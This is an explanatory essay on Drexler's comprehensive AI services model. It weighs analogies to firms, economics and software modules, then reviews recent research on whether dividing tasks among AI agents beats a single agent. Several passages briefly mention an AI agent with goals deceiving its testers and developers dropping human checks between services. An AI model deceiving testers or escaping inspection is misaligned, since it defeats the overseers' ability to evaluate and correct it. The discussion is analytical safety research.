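# AI services compared with the division of labor in firms, economies and software

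## What does the services model borrow from firms, economies and software?

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of the form that very capable AI might take. The engineer Eric Drexler developed it at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, circulating drafts from 2016 that he later collected in a long technical report. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that AI could match and then pass human ability across the whole range of tasks as a large collection of task-focused services. No single system has to be good at everything. When existing services can't handle a request, a development service can build one that does.

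Drexler bases his case for this services model partly on how laboratories already develop AI. The rest comes from comparisons with companies, which already achieve superhuman things by combining specialists, and with large software systems, which programmers already build from smaller parts that call on one another.

### The single agent and the collection of services

Drexler argued against an idea that he traces to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1966, Good imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including designing better machines, and so sets off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers on AI risk, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, usually assumed the machine would be a single agent that improves its own design, gets better at improving it, and acts on the world to pursue goals that may not match anyone else's.

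Such an agent contains everything that makes it capable, including the machinery that develops new capabilities. In Drexler's services model, that machinery is separate. Some systems do research and development, and each product they make can stay fixed while people test it. Drexler reasons that if AI can come to automate any human task, it can automate the AI research tasks that people still do, which speeds up further automation. No system has to rewrite itself for this to happen. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 talk that shares the report's title, Drexler said that the C in CAIS does the work of the G in AGI, artificial general intelligence.

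Sotala (2020) briefly defines an AI service as an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a task, using limited resources and in limited time. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps toward a goal someone has given it. The two overlap. A self-driving car is an agent because it plans and acts, and it also provides a service that ends on arrival. Drexler expects many such agents and treats them as products, but he denies that general capability requires one agent that contains all of it.

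Translation is Drexler's standard example of a capable system that is not an agent. The system takes in text, produces a version in another language, and is then finished. Drexler would want it to have as much knowledge of the world as possible, since translating a chemistry book requires knowledge of chemistry and translating a novel requires some understanding of human motives. He sees no reason for that knowledge to lead the system to plan anything beyond the translation.

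Drexler does not claim that the services model guarantees safety. The model is partly a description of current practice and partly a recommendation, and he warns that people could use services to build the agents he thinks unnecessary. Interacting services could also develop agent-like behavior that nobody intended. His case therefore relies heavily on the comparisons with firms and software. He needs them to show that the arrangement he thinks safer is also natural and efficient, so developers lose nothing by adopting it.

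### Specialists, modules and independent checks

Drexler draws on organizations for the claim that superhuman competence already exists, in structured bodies of specialists. A company that builds and runs a chemical plant needs organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations. People can learn these subjects separately and at the same time, and the daily work is divided in much the same way. The managers who coordinate this work need only a little of what each specialist knows. Drexler argues that if one opaque system did all of it, the divisions would reappear inside the system, where nobody could see them.

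His most striking evidence from machine learning is a 2017 translation system in which a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few small networks chosen from thousands. The networks had the same design but came to specialize during training in oddly specific points of grammar and meaning. So division of labor can emerge in a machine without anyone imposing it. The system is weaker evidence for separate services, because its networks learned together and none was a product that anyone could test or replace on its own.

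Drexler's own translation example also fits the comparison with organizations poorly. Employees have narrow knowledge as well as narrow jobs, and firms need so many of them largely because each one's knowledge is limited. Drexler's ideal translation system has a narrow job but very broad knowledge. A firm whose employees all knew everything might still divide its work, but it would need a reason other than limited knowledge.

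The services model borrows the ideas of modules and interfaces from software. A module is a part of a system that people can design, test and replace largely on its own. An interface is the agreed way for parts to exchange requests and results. For instance, an online shop sends a payment module a card number and an amount, and gets back an approval or a refusal. The shop's programmers don't need to know how the module produces that result, and the module's developers can rewrite its internal code without telling them.

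Drexler holds that decades of software engineering have settled on defining a system's architecture by what each part does and how other parts can use it. High-level services use lower-level ones, and a program may serve one client while being a client of several others. Some services, called orchestrators, mainly coordinate the rest by dividing a task, assigning the parts and combining the results. Drexler expects the structure of complex AI services to fall between a single block and many tiny pieces.

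In his account, breaking a system into parts makes it possible to understand, build and maintain. These benefits matter to people who have to work on the code with limited attention. An AI system that could take in a whole program at once might gain less from dividing it into parts, but its human overseers would gain as much as ever. Whether developers would keep the divisions for the overseers' sake would depend on incentives, and the history of software that people wrote for other people is not enough to answer that question.

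Drexler also borrows methods of checking from engineering practice more broadly. Developers can test a vision component by itself and then reuse it in a new product, and they can do the same with a component that predicts what people would approve of. Such a component is hard to test inside an agent with goals, since the agent may have an incentive to deceive the tester. Its results are easier to interpret when it is tested alone. Engineers on complex projects also compare rival proposals, send designs out for review and have one team attack what another defends.

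Drexler points out that all these checks depend on the systems involved being independent. He thinks a varied population of services would provide that independence, whereas several superintelligent agents with the same knowledge and objectives might in effect be one agent. But if a service that proposes a design and a service that reviews it run on the same underlying model, they may make the same mistakes, which would make the review less useful.

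### The economy as an analogy

In its discussion of organizations, the 2019 report mentions economics only briefly, in a remark about Adam Smith and pin-making. Economics has a much larger role in *Some comments on the CAIS paradigm*, a series that TJ and Rose wrote up in 2022 for the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. In one post, they suggest thinking of advanced AI as an economy. People want both to serve human needs, and AI will probably become so entangled with the economy that the two are hard to tell apart. It therefore seems reasonable to use what economists know about economies to reason about AI.

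The central observation is that modern economies contain many firms and no global monopoly that supplies everything. TJ and Rose attribute this to the efficiency of specialization. A family business does not make its own smartphones, and large companies do not each build their own search engine. By analogy, an AI service would do better to call on other services than to learn every task itself.

TJ and Rose concede that economies of scope push in the other direction. These are savings from producing several different things together instead of separately. A petrol station can sell snacks at little extra cost, and a factory that makes women's shoes can add a men's line fairly cheaply. TJ and Rose answer that such savings cannot extend across the whole economy, because otherwise a global monopoly would exist. They attribute the limit partly to the rising cost of coordinating a larger organization.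 But they leave open whether the limit holds at every level of intelligence, and allow that beyond some threshold AI might suddenly capture economies of scope that were previously out of reach.

That concession weakens the argument considerably. The absence of a global monopoly is partly due to competition law, and it is evidence about organizations whose human members learn slowly and whose head offices can absorb only so much information. If AI loosens those limits, the way firms are organized today becomes a poor guide to how AI developers will arrange capabilities. A language model that learns once from a broad body of text, and then translates, writes code and answers medical questions, looks very much like an example of economies of scope.

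TJ and Rose offer the analogy with economics as an introduction to a complicated report. They believe economics played some part in Drexler's model, but they don't claim he derived it from economics, and they acknowledge that it has other roots, including engineering. An early paper supports their belief. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed running software as a market in which programs would buy processor time and storage, charge one another for services and pass the costs along to the final user.

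The two authors thought that programmers had already reinvented a form of property rights in encapsulation, the practice of preventing one piece of software from tampering with another's data. They also argued that human society as a whole was the most intelligent system then known, judged by the range of goals it can achieve and how quickly and efficiently it achieves them. Yet they added that society as a whole typically has no goals of its own. The services model likewise assumes that a system can be intelligent without being a single mind with a will.

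### Testing an analogy

Miller and Drexler saw limits to such comparisons. Human markets rely on intelligent traders, so their success does not show that simple programs could trade, and the case for computational markets "cannot rest on analogy alone". They also noted that an operator can multiply a specialized program almost instantly and later remove the copies without causing anguish, that information is not used up as goods in a warehouse are, and that a computer system can make a rule impossible to break, while a legal system can only punish those who break it. They concluded that a form of organization that fails in human society may work in a computer system, and vice versa. A difference between AI services and firms therefore need not count against the services, and may equally mean that they can do something firms cannot.

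This suggests testing an analogy by identifying the mechanism that produces a result in the human or software case, then asking whether AI systems have that mechanism. If they do, the analogy is a reason to expect the same result. Otherwise, the analogy is not evidence for the result, though something else may still bring it about.

A pump manufacturer in Portugal that needs its manual in Finnish might hire a translation agency, because none of its engineers reads Finnish and learning it would take years. The manufacturer needs a translator for perhaps two weeks a year, so it would pay a permanent employee to sit idle the rest of the time, while the agency can spread a translator's time over many clients. The manufacturer can't judge the Finnish itself, so it relies on the agency's record.

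Now suppose that an AI system has drafted the manual and sends it to a translation service. The system could probably translate the manual itself. In a four-year update to *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2023) wrote that he had envisioned specialized systems for specialized services, but that large language models showed one general technology could supply many of them, including translation. Idle time matters little, since a program needs no salary between jobs and its hardware can be used for other work. Past performance is still a good reason to use the service, because developers can test a fixed version on thousands of texts before anyone relies on it, which no agency can do with a human translator. A small system built for translation may also cost less per page than a large general one.

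So the AI system might still call the service because of its price and reliability, even though it doesn't lack the skill, which was the manufacturer's main reason for outsourcing. As general models improve, outsourcing to make up for a missing skill should fade, but outsourcing because a service is cheaper or better tested can last. That service may turn out to be the same general model with different instructions.

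*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum more than four years after *Reframing Superintelligence*, criticizes the report on this point. It says the report neglects foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The essay interprets the report as describing a world where developers train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, but acknowledges that Drexler may not have meant this.

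Drexler's update grants much of the criticism. He had argued that packing every capability into one agent would add complexity for no benefit, and he now considers that argument "significantly (but not decisively)" weaker. He also thinks developers will probably build general agents, although he still sees little value in them. He keeps his claim about organization. Developers fit general models to particular roles through further training and prompts, which he thinks gives them better performance, lower costs and more reliable behavior. He adds that the same methods can make models differ from one another, which is relevant to the worry about independent review, though a new prompt seems unlikely to remove an error that two copies of a model share. The roles in such an arrangement are specialized, but the systems that fill them could often swap places, unlike a pump engineer and a Finnish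 translator.

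## Why do people specialize, and does copyable AI have the same reasons?

A pump engineer and a Finnish translator cannot do each other's jobs because each spent years learning only one trade. Economists have several explanations for why people specialize, and most of them depend on facts about people. People need practice to gain skill, have limited hours in a day, and cannot copy what they have learned into someone else's brain. A developer can copy a trained AI model at little cost, and each copy starts with everything the original learned. Some of the explanations should therefore apply to AI much better than others.

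### Practice, switching and invention

Adam Smith (1776), in *Of the Division of Labor*, described a small pin factory where ten men divided about eighteen operations among themselves, such as drawing the wire, cutting it and grinding the top to take the head. Together they could make about 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith thought a man working alone, with no training in the trade, could not make twenty a day. He attributed the difference to greater dexterity, the time saved by not switching between kinds of work, and the invention of machines.

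Adam Smith's figures for dexterity come from nail-making. A blacksmith who had never made nails might produce two or three hundred bad ones in a day, and one who sometimes made them could reach 800 or 1,000. Boys whose only trade was nail-making made more than 2,300. That practice took time they could have spent learning other skills, so they presumably couldn't do other blacksmith's work, such as shoeing a horse.

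An AI model also tends to improve at a task with more training on it, but the training doesn't use up the working time of the copies that later do the job. If a developer trains one model to make both nails and horseshoes, every copy has both skills. Dexterity would still be a reason to train separate models if training in one skill damaged the other, or if a model of a given size had no room for both. These problems occur, but a developer might solve them with a larger model or a better mix of training data before resorting to two models.

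Smith argued that specialization saves the time workers lose when they switch between tasks. His example was a country weaver who also farms and loses time walking between loom and field. Even a man who does both jobs in one workshop "saunters a little" before settling to the new one. A language model doesn't need to settle. It has to read whatever the new job requires, which takes some computing, but a specialist would have to read the same material. Using one general model may even save time or memory, because hardware that holds it can go from translation to accounting at once, whereas hardware that serves two specialized models must keep both in memory or stop to load the second.

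Doing two jobs can also divide a person's limited effort. *Automation Enables Specialization* describes a field experiment in which supermarket cashiers rotated between their usual job, scanning goods and taking payment, and a job that involved only scanning. Their scanning productivity was more than 10 percent higher in the narrower job, and learning did not explain the gain. In general, cashiers took longer to collect payment when they scanned faster, which suggests that the two tasks drew on the same supply of effort. An operator who wants AI to do both tasks at full speed can run two copies of the same model.

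Smith argued that people invent easier methods more readily when their whole attention is on one object. He gave the example of a boy whose job was to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine. The boy tied a string from the valve to another part of the machine so that the valve worked without him and he could go and play. Developers can reproduce this attention by assigning many copies of a general model to study one valve for a month, then install the improvement everywhere. Smith also credited some inventions to "philosophers", whose trade was to observe everything and who could therefore combine very dissimilar things. This second argument favors breadth, and one model that covers many fields seems well placed to make such combinations.

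Narrow jobs may also reduce what workers learn from one another. Loken, Silliman and Willen (2026), in *Within firm specialization*, registered an experiment in which 1,000 workers read descriptions of jobs that differ in how much they overlap with colleagues' jobs, then judge how well people would learn in them. The experiment measures beliefs about learning and about other things such as collaboration and motivation, but it does not measure learning itself. AI operators can avoid such a loss by pooling the experience of many copies and training the next version on all of it. Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars, whose developers can use millions of miles of driving a day.

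### A learning cost that developers pay once

Suppose a vet can do a clinic's accounts in one hour and the bookkeeper needs two. The vet is better at both surgery and accounts, but doing the accounts would take an hour away from surgery, so the clinic gains by leaving them to the bookkeeper. This is an example of comparative advantage. Because people can't do everything at once, they do best to specialize in the work where their lead over others is greatest or their lag is smallest.

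If the clinic could copy the vet for the price of some electricity, the copy could do the accounts while the original kept performing surgery. Computing would then be the scarce resource. An operator can usually choose which model to run on a given chip, so it makes sense to use the model that meets each job's required standard with the least computing. The operator never has to give the accounts to a worse model because a better one is busy elsewhere. Comparative advantage still matters between AI and people, whose hours remain limited, and perhaps between different kinds of hardware.

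Comparative advantage can arise even between people born with the same abilities. Rosen (1983), in *Specialization and Human Capital*, explained why such people would learn different things. Learning a skill takes the same investment however much the person later uses it, so the return on learning rises with use. A surgeon who operates every day gets more out of medical school than one who operates once a month. Two people with the same abilities therefore do better if each learns a different skill, uses it constantly and trades with the other.

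To see how much learning time specialization could save, imagine a hundred people who each have 60,000 hours to divide between learning and work, in an economy with equal demand for five fields that each take 2,000 hours to learn. If everyone learns all five, each person spends 10,000 hours learning and has 50,000 left for work. If everyone learns one, each has 58,000 hours left, which is 16 percent more. The group's total learning time falls from a million hours to 200,000. This leaves out any gain from being more practiced.

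Now suppose a developer pays $10 million per field to train AI in five fields. Training five specialized models costs $50 million, and so does training one model in all five fields. The training cost is the same whether the developer runs a hundred copies or a hundred thousand, so Rosen's reason to specialize no longer applies. If the fields overlap, the single model is cheaper. For example, if $8 million of each $10 million goes to abilities that every field needs, such as reading and following an argument, one broad model costs $8 million plus five times $2 million, or $18 million, while five models trained separately from scratch still cost $50 million.

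Limited lifetimes and memory give people more reason to specialize. A career leaves few years to benefit from training for a second profession, and people forget skills they don't use. A trained model lasts as long as someone keeps the file. It goes out of date, but one newly trained model can replace every copy.

A model can store only so much, because it has a finite number of parameters, the adjustable values that hold what it has learned, but plain facts seem to take up little of that space. Dwarkesh Patel observes in *What fully automated firms will look like* that Llama-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, already holds more about particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert does. If a human-level model had over a trillion parameters, most known facts would take up less than one percent of it. There is therefore little reason to leave plumbing out of a model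 that works as a physicist.

### Setting the gains against coordination costs

Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, put the benefits and the costs of specialization in one model. They too start from identical workers. Making a product requires a large number of tasks, all of them essential, and a team of n workers divides them equally, so each worker handles 1/n of the range. A worker's hourly productivity at one task is

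E = d · H^γ · T^θ

where T is the time spent learning that task, H is general knowledge, and d is a constant. The exponents γ and θ are positive, and θ measures how much additional learning time helps. In a larger team each worker has fewer tasks, and so has more time both to learn each one and to do it. When workers divide their time in the best way, output per team member is

B = A · H^γ · n^θ

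where A is another constant. With θ equal to one half, a team four times as large produces twice as much per person. If nothing else mattered, everyone in the market would join one enormous team.

Coordination costs limit specialization. Becker and Murphy write them as C(n), a cost per member that rises with the size of the team. In a larger team, each worker has a smaller share of the output and so more reason to shirk, anyone who does an essential task can demand more by threatening to withhold it, and there are more chances for misunderstanding. Net income per member is B − C, where B is income per member before coordination costs. The team is the best size when one more member would add as much to C as to B.

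For example, if A · H^γ is 10, θ is one half, and C equals n, net income per member is 10√n − n. A lone worker gets 9, and income per member is highest in a team of 25, where each member gets 25. If growing knowledge doubles the first term, the best team size rises to 100. Becker and Murphy use this effect to explain why specialization has increased over time. They estimate that no more than 15 percent of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 percent of American physicians in recent years.

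Coordination costs explain why specialization stops where it does. Most pediatricians don't confine themselves to one childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong and would have to take the child to several doctors. Liver disease and cancer are exceptions because they demand so much knowledge. People can also learn a second field instead of coordinating with someone who knows it, if the training isn't too expensive. Some people qualify in both economics and law, for example. Joint qualifications are rarer in health economics, which Becker and Murphy attribute to the much greater cost of a medical degree.

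An individual copy of a model needs no extra training to work in a second field, and narrowing its job doesn't make it more skilled, because its skill at each task came from training that someone has already paid for. In the equations, B no longer rises with n. Becker and Murphy consider this case in passing and conclude that the best team then has one member, as long as coordination costs rise with team size at all. Those costs may well be lower among copies of a model than among employees with conflicting interests, but there is still no reason to divide the work if doing so brings no gain.

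This result concerns only skill. Identical copies could still finish a large job sooner by sharing it, which experiments on teams of agents examine. The equation for E also leaves some room for specialized training, because more general knowledge, H, makes each hour of specific learning more productive. The AI equivalent would be a better general model that gains more from each dollar of further training in, say, tax law. A developer might sell this as a separate tax model or add the same training to the next general model.

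In *The Demand for Coordination*, Dessein and Santos (2003) criticize Becker and Murphy for leaving the sources of coordination costs out of their model. In Dessein and Santos's model, each worker tries to adapt a task to local conditions while keeping it consistent with everyone else's. Workers who follow fixed rules can have very narrow jobs without interfering with one another's work, but problems start when they have discretion. At Kodak, groups designing the parts of a camera in parallel made changes, often improvements, without telling the other groups, and the parts then did not fit together.

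Dessein and Santos find that easier communication often leads to less specialization. An organization that communicates well can give workers more discretion, and discretion makes broad jobs more useful. By this reasoning, fast communication between AI services could plausibly make them ever narrower for routine work with stable rules, but this is much less plausible for work that has to adapt as it goes along.

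### Separate learning or shared faculties?

Another of Drexler's arguments builds on his point that people can learn subjects such as chemistry and finance separately and at the same time, because the subjects depend on one another very little. People have to learn this way because human learning is slow and human knowledge is vast. He thought similar considerations apply in machine learning, and that "loosely-coupled bodies of knowledge call for loosely-coupled learning processes". He also thought it would be surprising if a single network design turned out to be best at proposing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French.

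The premise about knowledge seems right, but it does not fully support the conclusion. Ten students can learn ten subjects in the time that one student needs for one. A developer can save time in much the same way by spreading the training of a single model over thousands of processors, so learning in parallel does not require separate models. Separate models do let one team update the chemistry model without risking the finance model's performance.

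Specialization can also lower running costs, as it does in the 2017 translation system with its thousands of small networks. Drexler reports that this design, called a mixture of experts, made possible a thousandfold increase in the capacity of models, because only a few of the small networks work on any one fragment of a sentence and the system can therefore store far more than it uses at a given moment. Developers can get this benefit inside one model that they train and sell as a whole.

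Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, objected that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many AI services need similar faculties, it would probably be more efficient to unify them. The unified system would be better still if it could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, since developers would not have to keep retraining it. Ngo also doubted that complex tasks divide easily. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which changed as he wrote. He did not see how one service could do the understanding while another did the writing.

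Ngo expected systems that learn their own internal divisions to outcompete systems whose modules and interfaces people have to specify or understand, so he was not objecting to modules themselves.

His point about shared faculties matters more when more of the learning is common to all the fields. In the example with five fields, a common part of $8 million cut the training bill from $50 million to $18 million. A common part of $1 million would cut it only to $46 million. The success of language models across so many fields suggests that the common part is large. That is a reason to train the skills together, but a developer who has done so can still make specialized versions of the resulting model.

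### Why make specialized versions at all?

The most obvious reason to specialize AI models is the cost of running them after training. According to the essay that faulted Drexler for neglecting foundation models, general models cost more to run than specialized ones, so developers will want to compress a model as far as its task allows. A system doing a chief executive's work might need as much generality as possible, whereas a translation system could probably perform acceptably with far less computing.

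Suppose a general model costs three cents per job, and a small specialized one costs one cent per job but takes $1 million to develop. The small model pays for itself after 50 million jobs. With fewer jobs, the general model is cheaper. Becker and Murphy think later economists followed Smith too closely in treating market size as the main limit on specialization. For AI, market size may become the main limit again, because each specialized version needs enough customers to cover its development.

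Those customers need not provide steady work, since keeping an idle program costs little. Smith noted that the ploughman and the reaper were often the same man because each job lasts only part of the year. An AI that only reaps could be stored for the rest of the year.

Patel expects many specialists of this kind to come from distillation, which trains a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's behavior. A company might give each copy of a distilled data-center operator a deep understanding of every component in its cluster. He suspects that such models would share most of their facts and differ mainly in function, tacit knowledge and complex skills, which seem to take up many parameters. Patel is only "25% sure" that his essay roughly describes how fully automated firms will work. He also argues for breadth, since a firm that can spread the cost of training over thousands of copies could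 sensibly give them doctorates in every relevant field. One firm could use both kinds of model, with broad ones for difficult decisions and distilled ones for bulk work.

Limited context can turn identical copies of a language model into specialists. A model can take in only so much text at once, so one copy might read a company's leases while another reads its maintenance records. Each then knows its own documents better than the other does, and bringing the other up to date takes extra work. This specialization arises from the job and ends with it, and it weakens as models become able to take in more text.

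Access to private data may be a longer-lasting reason to specialize. Patel argues that if companies can copy skilled labor, their advantage over competitors will come from knowledge and data that others can't obtain. General Motors might get the equivalent of Tesla's engineers, but not Tesla's self-driving model or the hours of driving data used to train it. Still, the owner of private records can often let a general model consult them when needed, without training a separate model on them. Firms with different private data may therefore still use the same model.

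### When AI performs neighboring steps

The arguments so far are about which worker or model is best at each task taken alone. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a sequence of steps, in which the best way to do one step depends on who does the next. Firms in the model group steps into jobs. A worker's pay reflects every skill the job requires, even while the worker is doing the easiest part, and each handoff between workers has a cost.

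In one example, three workers with one task each cost 9 units in total, while one worker doing everything costs 30. Handoff costs raise the total for three workers to 18.5, which makes merging the first two jobs slightly cheaper, at 18. A large general model resembles an overqualified employee in that it may use expensive computing on queries that a small model could answer.

AI can remove the reason for dividing human jobs. Demirer and colleagues describe a job with a slow step that needs little skill, followed by a quick step that needs a lot. Two workers cost 26 and one costs 36, so the firm divides the job. If AI assistance reduces both steps to the same modest time and skill, one worker costs 16 and two cost 18. In their model, the result can also be the opposite, for example if managing the AI takes more skill than doing the step by hand.

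Comparative advantage can fail in this setting. In one of their cases, a data scientist defines a question, fetches data, analyzes it, drafts a report and presents it. AI can do the middle three steps in sequence, so the data scientist checks only the report. If the report is bad, the AI repeats all three steps. The expected human time is the time for one round of prompting and checking, divided by the probability that all three steps succeed.

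Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that a round of prompting and checking takes 60 minutes, and that the AI succeeds at the analysis 90 percent of the time and at the report 90 percent of the time. Both succeed in 81 percent of attempts, so the expected time is about 74 minutes. Fetching the data by hand takes 24 minutes. Giving that step to the AI as a separate job takes about 32 minutes, because someone has to check the data, so a human is the better choice for this step alone. But if the AI succeeds at fetching data 95 percent of the time, adding the step to the chain adds only about 4 minutes to the expected time. The AI should then fetch the data, since this saves the 24 minutes of doing it by hand.

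AI should therefore also help more when the steps it does well are next to each other. In a job of ten steps, for example, each step might take a person five minutes to do, or one minute to prompt the AI and check its work. The AI always succeeds at five of the steps and nearly always fails at the rest. If easy and hard steps alternate, the best arrangement takes 30 minutes. If the easy steps all come first, the AI can do them as one chain, prompted and checked once, and the job takes 26 minutes.

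These savings depend on the person being able to recognize a failure anywhere in the chain by looking at the final product, with no more effort than checking the last step alone. That is a generous assumption, because a report built on the wrong data may look perfectly good.

Demirer and colleagues tested their predictions by combining a database of occupational tasks with ratings of what AI could do and records of how people use Anthropic's models. They found that AI-performed steps tend to occur in runs, and that AI performs a smaller share of the steps in occupations where the suitable ones are scattered. Neighboring steps are often similar, so runs might appear even without a saving from chaining. The third finding addresses this problem better because it compares similar steps across occupations, and AI is more likely to perform such a step where it also performs the neighboring ones.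 All three results rely on a GPT model's ordering of the steps in each occupation, which may not match how people work.

In the model, either a single AI system or several specialized services could perform the whole chain, provided the services pass their results along without a person checking each one. A service that needs a person to approve its results would be at a disadvantage even if it did its own step very well. Developers who want the full savings therefore have a reason to remove human checks between services, although the chance to inspect work at those points is part of the services model's appeal for safety.

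## When does dividing a task among AI agents pay?

Once AI can perform a whole chain of steps, its operator has to decide whether to give them all to one agent or divide them among several. By Becker and Murphy's reasoning, one agent is the better choice if the agents would all be copies of the same model, because narrowing a copy's job doesn't make it more skilled and coordinating several agents takes extra work. Developers build teams of agents anyway, and often report better results. Since late 2025, several research groups have tried to find out whether those results come from dividing the work or from something simpler, such as using more computing power.

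### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final component joins their outputs without judging them. A centralized team has an orchestrator that assigns the work and checks it. Members of a decentralized team debate one another, and a hybrid team has both an orchestrator and some direct discussion between members. The study tested 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Every configuration had the same prompts, tools and limit on total rounds of reasoning, so each team member had fewer rounds than an agent working alone.

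Teams did best at financial analysis. A single agent completed 34.9 percent of these tasks on average and a centralized team completed 63.1 percent, a relative gain of 80.8 percent. The work divides naturally because one agent can read the news about a merger while another searches official filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. An agent working alone went through these sources one at a time and covered less material.

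Teams did worst at PlanCraft, a benchmark based on the game Minecraft in which each action depends on earlier ones. A single agent succeeded 56.8 percent of the time and an independent team 17.0 percent, a relative loss of 70 percent. Even the best kind of team did 39 percent worse than the single agent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team gave the lookup to one agent and had another check an inventory that all of them could already see. Across the six benchmarks, using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3 percent, but the effect varied widely between tasks.

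Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results and derived a rule of thumb that once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45 percent of tasks, adding agents tends to make things worse, because there is less left to gain and coordination takes as much work as before. The software engineering benchmark fits this rule, since a single agent solved 52.2 percent of the problems and every kind of team did slightly worse. Other benchmarks fit it less well. On a set of office tasks, a single agent succeeded 62.9 percent of the time, but a decentralized team did 5.6 percent better. On command-line tasks, a single agent succeeded only 34.4 percent of the time, but a centralized team did 19 percent worse.

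The statistical support for the rule is also weak. The model has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explains about 37 percent of the variation in results that the researchers held back when fitting it. A version that uses only the AI models' general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the other sixteen terms, most of them about coordination, add very little. The number of agents has no significant effect by itself, and neither do communication overhead, message density, duplicated work, efficiency or error amplification.

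The 45 percent figure depends on an interaction between the number of agents and the single agent's success rate. This interaction is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the fact that many configurations share a benchmark. The single agent's success rate is still a significant predictor on its own, and Kim and colleagues treat that as confirmation of their rule. The evidence seems weaker than that, since it mainly shows that tasks that are hard for one agent are also hard for teams. The model is more useful for ranking arrangements. It picks the best one for 87 percent of held-out configurations, compared with 20 percent for a random choice.

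Kim and colleagues also estimated from the agents' logs that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralized ones, where the orchestrator could catch them. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, to between 1.1 and 1.3 times the single agent's. The independent teams didn't vote on their answers, so central checking looks better in this comparison than it might against teams that did. More structure could also add errors. Failures such as misread messages, in categories that build on a taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, had a rate of 1.8 percent in centralized teams and 12.4 percent in hybrid ones.

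### Proofs that point in opposite directions

Theorists have tried to settle the question in general. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, proved that one agent with all the information can do at least as well as a team that passes messages. Suppose one agent reads a long report and sends a summary to a second agent, which answers a question about it. A single agent with the report could write the same summary and then answer from that, so it can always match the team, and it might do better by using details that the summary leaves out. In symbols,

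P(C) ≤ P(M)

where C is the full context, M is the messages that agents make from it, and P is the lowest error rate that anyone could achieve with each.

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) extended this result to any network of agents that passes work forward without loops. A planner, a worker and a critic that all read the same prompt add no information about the answer. New information has to come from outside, for instance from a database or a test that runs the code. A single agent with the same database and test can do at least as well as the network.

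Both proofs concern an ideal reader that uses everything in its context. Tran and Kiela tested real models on questions that require several linked facts, giving single agents and teams equal budgets of thinking tokens (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). The single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except one too small for useful reasoning. But the margin was small. In a later audit, *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) calculated that the teams were behind by 0.7 percentage points on average and ahead in 32 of 96 comparisons.

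Tang and colleagues, on the other hand, proved that a team's relative advantage grows without limit as a task gets longer. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, point out that this proof assumes several agents attempt every step and a selector usually picks a correct answer if any of them has one. Suppose an agent gets each step right 90 percent of the time, three agents try it, and the selector works 99 percent of the time. The team then gets 98.9 percent of steps right. Over 50 steps, a single agent succeeds about 0.5 percent of the time and the team about 58 percent. But the team makes at least three times as many attempts, its members' mistakes have to be independent, and the work isn't divided, because all three agents attempt every step.

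In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) divided a task about as finely as possible. The task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time. Twenty disks take just over a million moves, and each agent worked on a single move. The system sampled answers until one led the others by a set number of votes, and it discarded responses that showed signs of trouble. It completed the puzzle without an error. A system with a one-in-a-million chance of failure at each step would complete the puzzle without an error only about 35 percent of the time.

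The puzzle is unusually well suited to being divided among agents, because the next agent needs only the positions of the disks. Few jobs have a state that someone can write down so briefly and completely.

Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, tested six frameworks that design a team of agents automatically. They compared these teams with self-consistency, which here meant asking one model the same question five times and taking the most common answer. Self-consistency usually did better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the teams helped the two strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the designs had redundant roles and in effect just repeated the question.

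Jwalapuram and colleagues then built a task that should suit a team. The system receives long tables of share prices and a list of investors' trades. It must work out when each investor could have reached a target profit or loss, and which did so first or last. In a team the researchers designed themselves, one agent interpreted the problem. Ordinary code then assigned two agents to each investor, one to find the relevant prices and one to do the calculations. Code also made the final comparison between investors.

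According to Anchan and Sen's summary, the expert's design raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 with self-consistency to 96.5, for about 16 percent more money. The automatic frameworks gained at most 6.6 points at two to five times the baseline's cost. The expert's design hardly helped the older GPT-4o, which went from 22.1 to 22.6. Dividing a task can shorten the context a model has to handle, but it can't help much if the model fails at the small pieces.

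### The costs of long contexts and handoffs

Anchan and Sen think these results conflict mainly because each group leaves out something another includes. In their model, an agent that works alone accumulates an ever longer context, which may raise its error rate. A team can start each agent with a fresh context, but every handoff may lose information. Dividing the task is worthwhile if the errors it avoids outweigh the harm done by handoffs.

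Their example is a ledger with one transaction per step. They measure unreliability as log-loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the chance of success. Log-losses add up over steps where probabilities would multiply. The log-loss of a step is

g = 0.002 + 0.000005 × c

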